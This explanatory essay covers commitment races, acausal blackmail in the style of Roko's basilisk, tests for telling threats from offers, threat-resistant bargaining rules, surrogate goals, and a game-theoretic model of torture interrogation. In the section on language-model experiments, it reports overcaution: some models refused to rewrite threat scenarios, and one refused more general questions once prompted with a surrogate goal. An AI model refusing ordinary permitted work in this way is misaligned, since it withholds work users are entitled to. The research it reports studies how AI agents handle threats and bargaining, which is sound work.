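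Slantchev's crisis game shows how commitment can go wrong. A state that escalates alone gains 1 at the other's expense, and mutual escalation costs each state 5. If a state thinks the other will escalate with probability *e*, its expected payoff is 1 − 6*e* from escalating and −*e* from holding back, so escalating is better when *e* is below one fifth. Suppose two updateless agents each start out giving a 10 percent chance that the other has bound itself to escalate. Each expects 0.4 from escalating and −0.1 from holding back, so both bind themselves to escalate and both get −5. If one of them had started at 30 percent, it would have held back and they would have avoided the clash, but nothing guarantees that the two agents start with compatible beliefs.

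Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, makes this argument in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). He writes that two updateless agents that refuse to let each other's demands influence them are basically back to playing Chicken with simultaneous moves. He grants that updatelessness can prevent some foolish commitments, such as those an agent makes only because it never thought of a fairer option, but it does not remove the incentive to ignore the other side's demands.

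DiGiovanni also questions the assumption that a firm policy of fairness will make the other side comply. To avoid being exploited, the agent with this policy chose it without responding to the other side's policy. The other side may have reasoned in the same way. And two agents that aspire to the same decision theory can still reach different conclusions, because they model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence.

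Greater intelligence may not help much. As a Go player gets stronger, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not, because the copy improves at the same rate. Smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. DiGiovanni still thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he objects that people who are sure of this rely on arguments that don't establish it.

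### Committing before looking at the other side

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, takes the opposite view. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The post begins with a scenario set in 2050, in which people living in a utopia simulate other ways history might have gone, with the help of a friendly superintelligence. In one simulation they find a hostile AI that cares only about making paperclips. It knows that somebody may be simulating it, and it announces that it will one day simulate its simulators and torture them if they haven't made enough paperclips. The people inspect its code, find that the threat is genuine, and give in.

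According to the post, their mistake was to run the simulation before they had committed. If they had first made themselves unable to yield, the hostile AI would have had nothing to gain by threatening them. The same advice works for both sides, and the post argues that it removes the need to hurry. An agent only has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment, and before it has put so much computation into its decision that the other side can no longer work out what it decided.

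If both sides commit blind, their commitments may conflict, and the post uses a pie to show that the damage can be small. Each side decides what share to take without seeing the other's decision. If both settle on 49 percent, there is no conflict, and they can divide the remainder by a backup rule. Suppose instead that both settle on 51 percent, and that each also follows a rule about punishment. It destroys whatever the other side has above 49 percent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. The calculation runs like this:

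1. Each side manages to take 50 percent, and each destroys 1 point of the other's share, leaving both with 49.
2. Both are now 2 points short of 51, so each destroys 1 more point, leaving 48.
3. Both are 3 points short, which calls for another half point, leaving 47.5.
4. The steps keep shrinking, and both sides end up with 47 percent.

Together they have destroyed 6 percent of the pie, which is much better than war. The half-point rule discourages greed. Without it, someone could demand 70 percent at no risk, since he would get 70 from a timid opponent and still keep 49 against a firm one. Under the rule, a firm opponent left with only 30 percent is 21 points short and destroys another 10.5 points of his share, so he keeps at most 38.5.

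Within days, the author had lost confidence in the argument. The first worry was that an agent might accidentally imagine the other side accurately while still deciding what to commit to. The author then put the chance that the solution works at 75 percent. On April 16 the author added a second, "potentially fatal" flaw. An agent might commit to punishing greed except when its opponent became immovable without knowing about this exception. The exception seems harmless, because it saves the agent from pointless fights with opponents who are already immovable, and it can't tempt anyone to become immovable, since it excludes those who knew of it. But if sensible agents all add the exception, the agents who do best are those who made themselves immovable without thinking about it, so the race starts again. The author still thinks the pie rule could keep a small overlap from turning into a disaster,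 which is a much weaker claim than the one in the title.

A commenter had offered a different defense, which does not depend on when anyone looks. When an agent refuses to deal with a rock that makes demands, it is punishing the earlier decision to become one. The boss can't respond to anything after hypnosis, but he could when he was thinking of booking the session. If he expects mayors to refuse bosses who have bound themselves, he won't book it, because going through with it would lose him 1. If many immovable bosses turn out to have hidden where their commitments came from, mayors will come to suspect all of them, and hiding will stop working.

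This is the best answer to the crime boss, because it denies that a threatener who binds himself first is beyond the influence of a refusal. It works only if the threatener's expectations affected his decision to become unyielding. Refusal could not have deterred a boss who was born stubborn, or who bound himself without considering how mayors respond, and a mayor who refuses him loses 90 more than she had to. The post raises this difficulty, asking how a refusal could influence a simpler mind that cannot simulate the one refusing. Its tentative answer is that even a complicated mind may decide by simple rules, which a simpler mind can foresee. That may sometimes be true, but the mayor still has to judge from a video which kind of boss she is dealing with.

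### When moving first wins

Game theorists avoid some of these puzzles by fixing the order in which the players commit. *Commitment and Extortion* (Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer, 2007) gives an example in which only a threat helps. One player picks a row and the other a column, and the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

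The column player does better with left whatever the row player does, so the row player picks top and both get 2. An unconditional commitment to left changes nothing, and one to right leaves the column player with 1. But suppose the column player can commit first to playing right if the row player picks top and left if the row player picks bottom. The row player would then get 0 from top and 1 from bottom, so it picks bottom and the column player gets 3. In general, the player who commits first starts with its favorite outcome, threatens the harshest available punishment for every alternative, and checks whether the other player would rather comply, moving to its next favorite outcome if not.

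Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, let commitments depend on other commitments, as the boss's does. Their example is the secret letters in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters call for retaliation. Ordering retaliation would then bring on the attack it was meant to prevent, just as the mayor's hypnosis brings on exposure. If Britain had committed first, it could have made the equivalent demand of the enemy.

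They also ask whether a third party can protect the target with a "threat to the threat". In their example, the first player tells the second to give him the outcome he wants, and threatens otherwise to leave the decision to a third player, who will choose what the second likes least. If the third player has already promised to choose something milder in that event, the second has no reason to comply, and the first has no reason to make the threat. But the promise has to come before the threat. If the third player commits last, she can see that her promise would leave her worse off, so nobody will count on it. The plan to build AIs that would punish any AI that tortures simulated people is a threat to a threat, so it may have the same weakness.

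When neither side commits first, the theory hardly narrows down the outcome. Kalai and colleagues prove that if two players choose conditional commitments at the same time, and the set of possible commitments is rich enough, there are equilibria for every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least as much as the other can hold him down to. The boss can always hold the mayor down to −10, and she can always hold him down to 0. So the peaceful outcome, blackmail, and an arrangement in which he blackmails her half the time are all equilibria. Only outcomes such as the one in which both lose are excluded. Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Sequential commitment games*, show that for two players a suitable order of commitments leads to an outcome that neither could improve on without hurting the other. That would be little comfort to the mayor, since paying the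 boss is such an outcome.

Moving first isn't always an advantage. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2015) study two people who take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Before each round, both can visibly commit to a share, which slightly reduces their payoff, and by more for a larger share. If each round of delay shrinks the pie's value by a tenth, the first to propose ends up with about 47 percent and the second with about 53, the reverse of the usual result. In a model by Caruana and Einav, players can change their minds as often as they like but lose some payoff each time, and the prospect of that loss is what commits them. With two players and two actions each, the outcome doesn't depend on the order or timing of the moves.

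A commitment also has to be visible. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in how the second player observes the first player's move eliminates the first player's advantage. If the second player is sure what the first has done, she will dismiss any sign to the contrary as an error. The first player could then do something else without her reacting, so his commitment gains him nothing. van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, objected that this holds only if the players never randomize. Schlag (2001) then found that almost all of a wide range of learning processes allow the outcome in which the first player has no advantage, but in the experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A little noise may therefore be harmless in practice.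 None of this work suggests that a commitment helps when the other side can't observe it at all.

Making a commitment visible can also be difficult or risky. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) describe a country that could avoid a war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. Similarly, an agent that reveals its code to prove that it will refuse one threat may show whoever reads it how to make a better one.

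### Whether the person or the AI is bound first

Roko's AI could be the first mover even though someone living now decides before it exists. If she could work out what the AI would be bound to do, and adapted to it, the AI would have moved first. The AI could even bind itself after she chooses, as long as it does so before it finds out what she chose. For example, it could adopt a policy of punishing all refusers before it consults any records of them.

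But the boss's hypnosis worked because the mayor watched the video, and Roko's reader has nothing comparable to watch. She can only guess what a future AI might do, and she can't tell a real commitment from a bluff. An AI that bound itself without her being able to know would repeat the Soviet mistake in *Dr. Strangelove* of keeping a deterrent secret. The 2025 post advises people to commit before they look at the other side, and she is in effect still at that stage because she has no way to look.

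A superintelligent AI might learn a good deal from surviving records about the person it threatens, while she can learn almost nothing about it. In a commitment race, an agent's commitment influences others only if they can detect it, so this imbalance helps her if the records show that she refuses threats and hurts her if they show that she would have yielded to a real one.

The remaining danger is the outcome in the third row of the table, where both sides are committed and neither benefits. The AI might commit itself without knowing whether people have committed to refuse, betting that they will give in. It may lose very little by torturing people, and the boss's calculation shows that a threatener in that position can accept a low chance of success. But the boss was betting that his video would arrive in time, and the AI has no video to send, so it would probably do as well by bluffing.

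The AI's builders could send a threat on its behalf. If a group announced today that it was designing an AI to punish everyone who hadn't helped, and could prove that the design would survive, readers would be in the mayor's position on election night. But this would be an ordinary threat from living people rather than acausal blackmail, and the police could arrest them before they finished the machine.

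## Telling threats from offers, and limiting the harm when refusal fails

Yudkowsky's advice to respond to offers and ignore threats helps only people who can tell the two apart, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure. A threatener is in effect offering to hold back in exchange for what he wants, and both sides do better if the target accepts than if the threat is carried out.

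Stuart Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) compares two cases. In the first, a man has letters about an affair that would embarrass both him and his lover, and he commits to publishing them unless she pays. In the second, he owns something that he values at £9 and she values at £1,000, and he commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. In both cases he commits to doing something that is bad for him unless she does what he wants, and she would rather he hadn't made the commitment. Yet most people would call the first case blackmail and the second normal haggling. Armstrong wanted to know why, because an AI designed to resist blackmail should still be able to negotiate.

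### Three tests

In a reply to Armstrong, Yudkowsky suggested asking whether the threatener would bother if his target ignored such threats. The baron who had an affair with the countess would keep quiet if she never paid, so his demand is a threat. A baker would still keep his bread from a customer who ignored the price, so he is making an offer.

Another test is whether carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener. Ellsberg thought that it usually would, but this test wrongly counts the man with the £9 object as a blackmailer, because he would lose 50p by turning down £9.50. It also misses someone who loves blowing up cars and wants $10,000 to leave one alone. He is surely a blackmailer, but he loses nothing by carrying out his threat. That example comes from the discussion of *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post by Vladimir Nesov. It is awkward for Yudkowsky's test too,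 since the man would blow up the car even if its owner ignored him. Another commenter there pointed out that such a test gives people a reason to make themselves sadistic, so that their threats look like offers.

The third test compares what happens to the target with a default, meaning what would have happened if nobody had made a demand. In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong sets out a model in which the blackmailer either leaves the default alone or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, he decides whether to follow through. The model counts this as extortion if four conditions hold:

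- The victim's surrender is the best outcome for the blackmailer.
- Surrendering leaves the victim worse off than the default.
- Following through leaves the blackmailer worse off than dropping the threat or never making it.
- Following through leaves the victim worse off than the default.

The last condition is the most useful for telling extortion from hard bargaining. Negotiators often threaten each other, but usually only with walking away, which leaves the other side as well off as it was before the talks.

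Richard Kennaway, replying to Armstrong in 2013, said the default was simply the state of things before the negotiation. A seller adds an option to that default, while a blackmailer takes the default away. Armstrong answered with a harder case. Someone owns a bauble that can save a civilization that will otherwise die, and he has bound himself to reject any offer below 99.9 percent of everything the civilization has. If the civilization bought the bauble, about 0.1 percent of its people would survive.

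| Test | Baron with the letters | Owner of the bauble | Roko's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would he or it do this if the target ignored such demands? | No: a threat | He would lower the price, but might not give the bauble away: unclear | No, if punishing gains it nothing: a threat |
| Would carrying it out be costly? | Yes: a threat | Yes, he would lose a sale: a threat | Slightly: barely a threat |
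| Would it leave the target below the default? | Yes: a threat | No, if the default is that the civilization dies: an offer | Yes, if the default is that the AI leaves people alone: a threat |

Yudkowsky thought the bauble raised a different problem, how to divide the gains from a trade. If the buyers could prove that they were committed to paying no more than 10 percent, an owner who followed causal decision theory would sell at that price. If an even split were fair, perhaps a rational buyer should refuse to pay much more than half and a rational owner should refuse to take much less. But Yudkowsky admitted that nobody had worked out what a fair division is, and Armstrong replied that he had seen no theory that clearly separates dividing the gains from blackmail.

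Oscar Cunningham suggested that there is no distinction to draw between threats and offers. If the baron destroys the letters, he and the countess each escape a loss of 100, so they have 200 to share. The obvious split is 100 each, which is what they get if he destroys the letters and she pays nothing. By asking her for 10, he is claiming 110 of the 200. Someone who always insists on a fair share would refuse him without deciding whether to call it blackmail. The same reasoning applies to Roko's AI, since the obvious split is that it tortures nobody and nobody pays. It helps less with the object worth £9 to one person and £1,000 to another, because there is no equally obvious way to share the £991.

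### Where the default decides the answer

Cunningham's obvious split depends on what people regard as normal, which they often disagree about. Armstrong writes that during the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets thought countries could normally station missiles on an ally's territory, as the Americans were doing in Turkey. Once Soviet ships were sailing toward the American blockade, nuclear war seemed to be the default, so almost nothing either side did could count as extortion.

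Smaller disputes work the same way. A union may think the default is the company's long-standing level of pay, while the managers think it is the company making a profit. A photographer who follows an adulterous couple and sells them the pictures is a blackmailer. But if he caught them by accident while photographing somebody else, he could say he is charging for the service of suppressing the pictures.

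Yudkowsky's test also needs a default, though it seems to avoid one. In *Semi-open thread: blackmail*, Armstrong imagines two siblings in a desert whose mother will die unless one of them stays to shade her. Both would rather go to Olympus. One slips away first, knowing that the other will feel forced to stay. Applying the test means working out whether he would have gone if his sibling ignored such pressure. If ignoring it means staying put regardless, he would have gone happily, because their mother would still have shade. But if it means leaving whatever he did, he would have had to stay himself. The result therefore depends on what the sibling does by default.

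Whether a demand is a threat or an offer can also depend on who makes it. One reply to Nesov considers a bystander who wants $1,000 to rescue a drowning child. If he would have rescued the child anyway, he is a blackmailer. An AI that cares only about paperclips would have let the child drown, so the same demand from it is an offer to trade.

Nesov also distrusted the default because it is no longer possible once somebody has made a threat, and he found it odd that an impossible outcome should affect what the target does next. He suspected that "blackmail" is just what it feels like when the mind has already judged that it should not cooperate. If so, a rule against giving in to blackmail leaves the difficult part of the decision to intuition.

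A defender of Roko's AI could say that people had a duty to give and that the AI is only enforcing it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that laws against failing to help in an emergency are technically extortion if the person they punish would not have helped by default. People accept such laws because the average person benefits from them. Few would accept torture as a penalty for keeping their disposable income, but the example shows how changing the default can turn extortion into law enforcement.

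Lawyers rely on norms to settle such cases. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman starts from the rule that threatening a permissible act is ordinarily permissible, which he calls bargaining, while threatening an impermissible act is ordinarily impermissible, which is extortion. He reserves "blackmail" for cases where the act would be permissible but the threat is not. By this standard Roko's AI is an extortionist, whatever it says about duty. The standard is good enough for a person, but it can't guide two AI systems that share no norms.

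The target may not need a definition that separates threats from offers. Another reply to Nesov points out that people who pay blackmailers encourage others to dig up dirt on them, while people who pay merchants encourage others to stock things they want. Her decision should depend on whether she would be better off if others knew that she refuses this kind of demand. That can be hard to work out, but the answer is the same whether the demand is called a threat or an offer.

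### Bargaining rules that do not reward destruction

Some writers have tried instead to find a rule for sharing gains under which no one benefits from acquiring the power to hurt people. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the LessWrong user Diffractor, starts from the CoCo value, an older rule for players who can pay each other. The players do whatever earns the most in total, then divide the total according to how they would fare in a fight in which each tried to maximize her own winnings minus the other's. This rule rewards threats, because a player who gains a way to hurt the other can demand $500 for not using it if the other would pay $1,000 to avoid the harm.

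Diffractor first proposed that the players divide the gains based on what each would really do if talks broke down, rather than on what each would do only because the other hates it. But there are usually many such fallback points, with no principled way to choose one. A commenter also objected that a driver in a game of Chicken who can choose any policy might sincerely choose to drive straight.

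Diffractor then proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. With two players, an imaginary coin toss decides who moves first. The first player chooses an action, pays the other just enough to do what is best for the pair, and keeps the rest of what that action can yield. The other player gets whatever remains of the largest total the two could earn together. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what they get over the two orders.

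Suppose Bob owns a field next to Alice's orchard. If he plants the crop he prefers, he earns $40 and she earns nothing. If he plants clover, which attracts bees, he earns $20 and she earns $60. Clover brings in the larger total, $80, and Alice can pay Bob to plant it. Under the ROSE value, she pays him the $20 he would lose, and each ends up with $40. Now suppose Alice gets a machine that can destroy $100 of Bob's money at no cost to her. The table shows what each rule gives them, including when she can set the machine to go off only if he doesn't plant clover.

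| What Alice can do | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Only pay Bob | Alice $20, Bob $60 | Alice $40, Bob $40 |
| Destroy $100 whatever he plants | Alice $70, Bob $10 | Alice $40, Bob $40 |
| Destroy $100 only if he doesn't plant clover | Alice $60, Bob $20 | Alice $50, Bob $30 |

In the second row, the machine earns Alice an extra $50 under the CoCo value and nothing under the ROSE value. Using it would lower what Bob gets from either crop by the same amount, so she would still have to pay him $20 to switch to clover.

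When Alice can do nothing except pay, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only rule that meets five conditions. Nobody gets less than they can guarantee themselves. A free power to destroy changes nothing, nor do options that merely duplicate others. The players waste nothing, and Bob never loses by having more options. With the numbers above, the proof runs as follows:

1. Replace Bob's preferred crop with a button that gives each of them $40. He can guarantee himself $40 and so can she, and there is only $80 to share, so each gets exactly that.
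2. Give Bob the power to destroy any amount of either player's money. By the condition on threats, nothing changes.
3. Give him back his preferred crop. He could already get the same result by pressing the button and destroying Alice's $40, so again nothing changes.
4. Take away the button and the power to destroy. With fewer options Bob can't get more than $40, but his preferred crop still guarantees him that much. He therefore gets $40, and Alice gets the other $40.

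Diffractor also proved that, for any number of players who can pay each other, giving players the power to destroy unconditionally, at no loss to themselves, leaves everyone's ROSE value unchanged. The proof that no other rule would work covers only the simple case, and no one has yet proved that the method always yields a solution when the players can't pay each other.

The third row shows the weakness that Diffractor acknowledges. If Alice moves first and sets the machine to punish only Bob's preferred crop, his best remaining choice is clover, so she keeps all $60 without having to pay him. If Bob moves first, she gets $40 as before, which makes her average $50. A conditional threat therefore still earns her $10 more, but making the threat worse doesn't increase that gain, even if the machine would destroy $1,000. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably deals with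 conditional threats, though it still needed a lot of work.

Roko's AI makes a conditional threat because it tortures only those who refuse, so it could still gain something from a target who bargained by the ROSE value. But that target would not give up more just because somebody had imagined a longer torture.

### Making the threatened harm harmless

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to limit the harm from threats, on the assumption that some will succeed and that threateners will carry out others. Suppose Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice says she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking him unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his agent the surrogate goal of stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money, which it values exactly as much as stopping the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance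 of getting her way. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

If the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 and his agent refuses 30 of 100 threats, Alice would ordinarily carry out those 30, costing Bob $30,000 and herself $3,000. With the surrogate goal, she still spends $3,000, but Bob loses nothing. Both gain if the agent also accepts a slightly cheaper substitute, such as burning $95. If burning money costs Alice exactly as much as the advertisements, she has no reason to prefer it, so Bob might make his agent slightly less willing to give in to the original threat.

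A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. It means a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. They don't have to agree on what is fair, because each still demands what it would have demanded anyway. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives another example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs demand 50 percent and 80 percent of the same thing, and one of them will set off a doomsday device if they can't agree. They could keep both demands but arrange that, if talks fail, each will try to seize power without using such a device. That outcome is still bad, but it is better for both than having the device set off.

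### Experiments with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can act on a surrogate goal. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tries to make a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. Each scenario has three versions: one with an ordinary threat, such as spreading rumors about the restaurant; one with a surrogate threat, in which the company burns the same amount of its own money; and one with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers wanted each model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without giving in more often to pointless ones. They sampled 20 answers per scenario to measure this.

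They compared three main methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Three steps.** The model first decided whether a scenario contained a surrogate threat. In a separate context, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. It then responded to the rewritten version without seeing anything about surrogate goals. In a variant, the researchers trained a model to do the rewriting.
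- **Fine-tuning.** They trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats as a model had answered the matching ordinary threats, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.

Fine-tuning reproduced the original behavior best, with the three-step method close behind and prompting far worse. The researchers also checked whether the models had started to protect money from fire when nobody was threatening anyone. Using 1,216 other scenarios, they compared each model's choices with those it made before it had a surrogate goal.

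| Method | Approximate change in behavior when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Prompting, without written reasoning | More than 10 |

The three-step method had the fewest side effects because a model that detects no surrogate threat answers as it normally would. Prompting also lowered some models' scores on tests of general ability. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more questions, but GPT-4's scores did not drop much.

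These are old models. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave usable results for the three-step method. The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behavior before testing. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to follow, while others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The agents could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business might answer hostile advertisements with its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Most importantly, nobody played the threatener, so although the experiments show that a model can treat two threats alike, they don't show that a threatener would believe this and choose the harmless one.

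### What nobody has proved

A safe Pareto improvement is better for everyone by definition, but agents may still prefer different ones, or none. In 2024, Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which agents would all choose the same improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk says those results rest on assumptions it would like to relax or understand better.

Making conflict less harmful may also make the parties greedier. If Bob decides how hard his agent should bargain, he may tell it never to give in, because burned money doesn't hurt him. Alice could foresee this and go back to threatening him with advertisements. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent has one before it makes any other bargaining commitments. The agent itself then decides what to demand, and it cares about the money Alice might burn.

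The problem of the default also arises here. Oesterheld has pointed out that even if an arrangement is better for everyone than their default way of bargaining, that does not explain why they would choose it over some third option.

Developers might even rule out surrogate goals by accident, through a rule that seems prudent. The agenda gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal.

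### What a person could use

Someone worried about Roko's AI can use almost none of this. Its demand counts as a threat under the tests, at least if the AI would leave her alone by default, but she probably knew that already. The ROSE value is a rule for players who know each other's options and can pay each other, and she has no way to make a future AI accept it.

To adopt a surrogate goal, she would have to care about something harmless, such as the AI wasting electricity, as much as she cares about torture, and the AI would have to believe her. People can't choose their values like that. Even if she could, she would have to remain as willing to give in as before, so the AI would still have the same reason to threaten her. If she expects a refusal to deter it, she should refuse instead.

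People who build AI agents could give them surrogate goals. If an agent cares about its owners, others have a reason to threaten the owners, and a surrogate goal might redirect those threats toward something nobody minds losing.

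## Why a torturer's threats and promises lose credibility

Unlike the blackmailers in earlier sections, who make their demand once, a torturer can repeat his every hour, and he learns something about his victim each time she answers or stays silent. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Epistemic objection to torture part two* (2012) sets out the economist Roger Koppl's two conditions for torture to be a reliable source of information. The torturer must be able to recognize the truth, and the suspect must believe that he will stop once she tells it. She must also believe that he will carry on if she says nothing. A rational suspect may have reason to doubt both the promise and the threat.

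### Baliga and Ely's model

Baliga and Ely (2016), in *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, model a torturer who holds one suspect. She may know nothing, or she may have a fixed amount of information, such as the places where her group has hidden bombs. She knows which is true, while he knows only the probability. He can check whatever she tells him, so a false confession is worth no more to him than silence. Each period of the interrogation has four steps:

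1. The torturer demands some amount of information. If he demands nothing, there is no torture in that period.
2. The suspect gives him that amount or she doesn't. A suspect who knows nothing can't.
3. If she complies, he leaves her alone until the period ends. Otherwise he tortures her until it ends.
4. He decides afresh what to demand in the next period.

The torturer gains 1 from each unit of information, and the suspect loses 1 by revealing it. Each period of torture lowers her payoff by *s* and his by *t*. His loss may come from moral disgust, the risk of prosecution, or time he could have spent on another suspect. He therefore tortures only when he expects to learn something. He can commit himself for only one period at a time.

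Suppose that *s* and *t* are both 1, that an informed suspect has 10 units of information, and that the torturer is 75 percent sure the suspect is informed. If he could commit to torturing the suspect for ten periods unless she told him everything, an informed suspect would lose 10 either way and might as well talk at once. The torturer would have a 75 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 25 percent chance of losing 10 by torturing someone who knows nothing, so he would gain 5 on average. In general, if he thinks the suspect is informed with probability *m*, each unit he demands is worth *m* − (1 − *m*)*t*/*s* to him on average, and he should start only if this is positive.

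But the torturer can't commit to torturing for ten periods. If every informed suspect talked immediately, anyone still silent after the first period would have to be ignorant, and he would have no reason to go on torturing her. An informed suspect who foresees this can stay silent for one period, pass as ignorant and go free, so the threat to continue fails.

The torturer's promise to stop lacks credibility for the opposite reason. A suspect who reveals one bomb to end the torture has shown that she knows something, and she may well know about other bombs. Stopping would then seem wasteful to the torturer, and innocent lives may depend on what else she knows. If she expects him to break his promise, she has less reason to reveal the first bomb.

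### How the torturer's belief changes

The threat lasts only if informed suspects give in slowly enough that silence remains suspicious. The table applies Baliga and Ely's equations to 120 suspects, 90 of them informed, when the torturer threatens each with up to three periods of torture. It uses the same costs as before and ignores any loss from delay.

| Period | Still silent at the start | Informed among them | Torturer's belief | Talk in this period | Each reveals in total |
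|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90 | 75% | 30 | 3 units |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 67% | 30 | 2 units |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30 | 1 unit |
| Afterward | 30 | 0 | 0% | | |

An informed suspect loses 3 whether she talks in the first period or endures all three, so she is willing to do either. If more than 30 talked in the first period, the torturer's belief that a remaining suspect was informed would fall below 67 percent. His losses from two more periods of torture would then outweigh the expected value of the information, so he would stop. A suspect who held out would therefore lose only 1, so nobody would talk and lose 3.

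The torturer gains nothing overall, because he learns 180 units and inflicts 180 periods of torture, half of them on people who know nothing and half on informed people who hold out. He would do better to threaten a single period. All 90 informed suspects would then reveal one unit each, and he would torture the 30 who know nothing once each, for a net gain of 60, or half a unit per suspect. If he could bind himself for ten periods, he would gain 5 units per suspect.

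Even these figures assume that the torturer stops once a suspect has revealed the agreed amount. Baliga and Ely show that this can happen if she refuses to say more because she expects that one further answer would lead her to reveal everything else she knows. He expects her to refuse, so he has no reason to torture her. But she could reason the same way from the start. In the version of their model with no deadline, there is also an equilibrium in which she never talks and he never tortures her, provided that losing all her information would be worse for her than one period of torture.

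With equal costs, the torturer can threaten *k* periods only if his initial belief is at least *k*/(*k* + 1). He needs to be 90 percent sure to threaten nine. For any costs, Baliga and Ely prove that *k* can't exceed the largest number for which

(1 − *m*) × [*t*/(*s* + *t*) + *t*/(2*s* + *t*) + … + *t*/(*ks* + *t*)] ≤ *m*.

This limit is loose, since in the example it allows 29 periods and the exact solution allows three. But the limit does not depend on how much the suspect knows. She will never give up more than she would lose by being tortured, so the most he can extract is *k* times *s*, even if she knows the location of every bomb in the city.

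The torturer does worse the more often he can reconsider. In the example, he can credibly threaten three days of torture if he reviews his decision daily, but only three hours if he reviews it hourly. As the periods between reviews approach zero, so does the value of torture. If the information is useful only when complete, like the combination that disarms a bomb, he gets nothing once the periods are short enough, because a suspect with only the last digit left to reveal would rather endure one more period of torture than give it up.

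### A ticking bomb does not help

People who defend torture often imagine a bomb that will explode at a known time. The deadline helps make the promise to stop believable, because a suspect who talks an hour beforehand knows that the torturer has only an hour to extract the rest. But the torturer has to wait until the deadline is near to use this. Once he starts, he must be willing to continue until the end, even though he can always pause. He must therefore prefer torturing for two periods to pausing and torturing only in the last one, not just to giving up. In the example, he would have to start out 75 percent sure to torture for two periods and 87.5 percent sure for three, compared with 67 and 75 percent when there is no deadline.

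These thresholds are high for some real interrogations. In *Tortured Logic*, Schiemann (2017) cites political scientist Darius Rejali's estimate that French forces in the Battle of Algiers arrested at least 15 innocent people for every insurgent. A torturer who picked one of those prisoners at random would have had about a 6 percent chance of holding an insurgent. In Baliga and Ely's model, even one period of torture would be worthwhile only if it was at most a fifteenth as bad for him as for the prisoner.

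The advice in two manuals fits the model fairly well. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote warns that giving a little information leads to more torture, and advises prisoners to stay silent. A CIA manual tells interrogators to ease the pressure after a confession and present this as a reward that will last while the prisoner cooperates. However, the manuals do not show how often either side follows this advice.

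The model leaves out the possibility that a torturer will treat a detainee's failure to answer as proof that he is withholding information. Glenn Carle, a former CIA interrogator, recalls superiors who did this in a comment published with Schiemann's article. They wanted more pressure on the detainee, and when Carle said that the man probably didn't know, they took it as a sign that Carle had "fallen in love" with him. A torturer who reasons like this never concludes that a silent suspect is ignorant, so his threat to continue stays credible. His promise to stop becomes much less credible, because once a suspect has told him everything, he will take the lack of further answers as withholding.

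### Why harsher torture need not help

In Baliga and Ely's model, a torturer with only one method would do better if it hurt the suspect more and were no worse for the torturer. But harsher methods are usually worse for the torturer too, and having one available can undermine a milder one.

Suppose a bomb will explode after two periods and the torturer is 85 percent sure the suspect is informed. Each of them loses 1 from a period of sleep deprivation. With waterboarding, the suspect loses 2 and the torturer loses 5. If he could use only sleep deprivation, his best plan would be to use it in both periods, for an expected gain of 1.1. An informed suspect would lose 2 whether she talked or held out.

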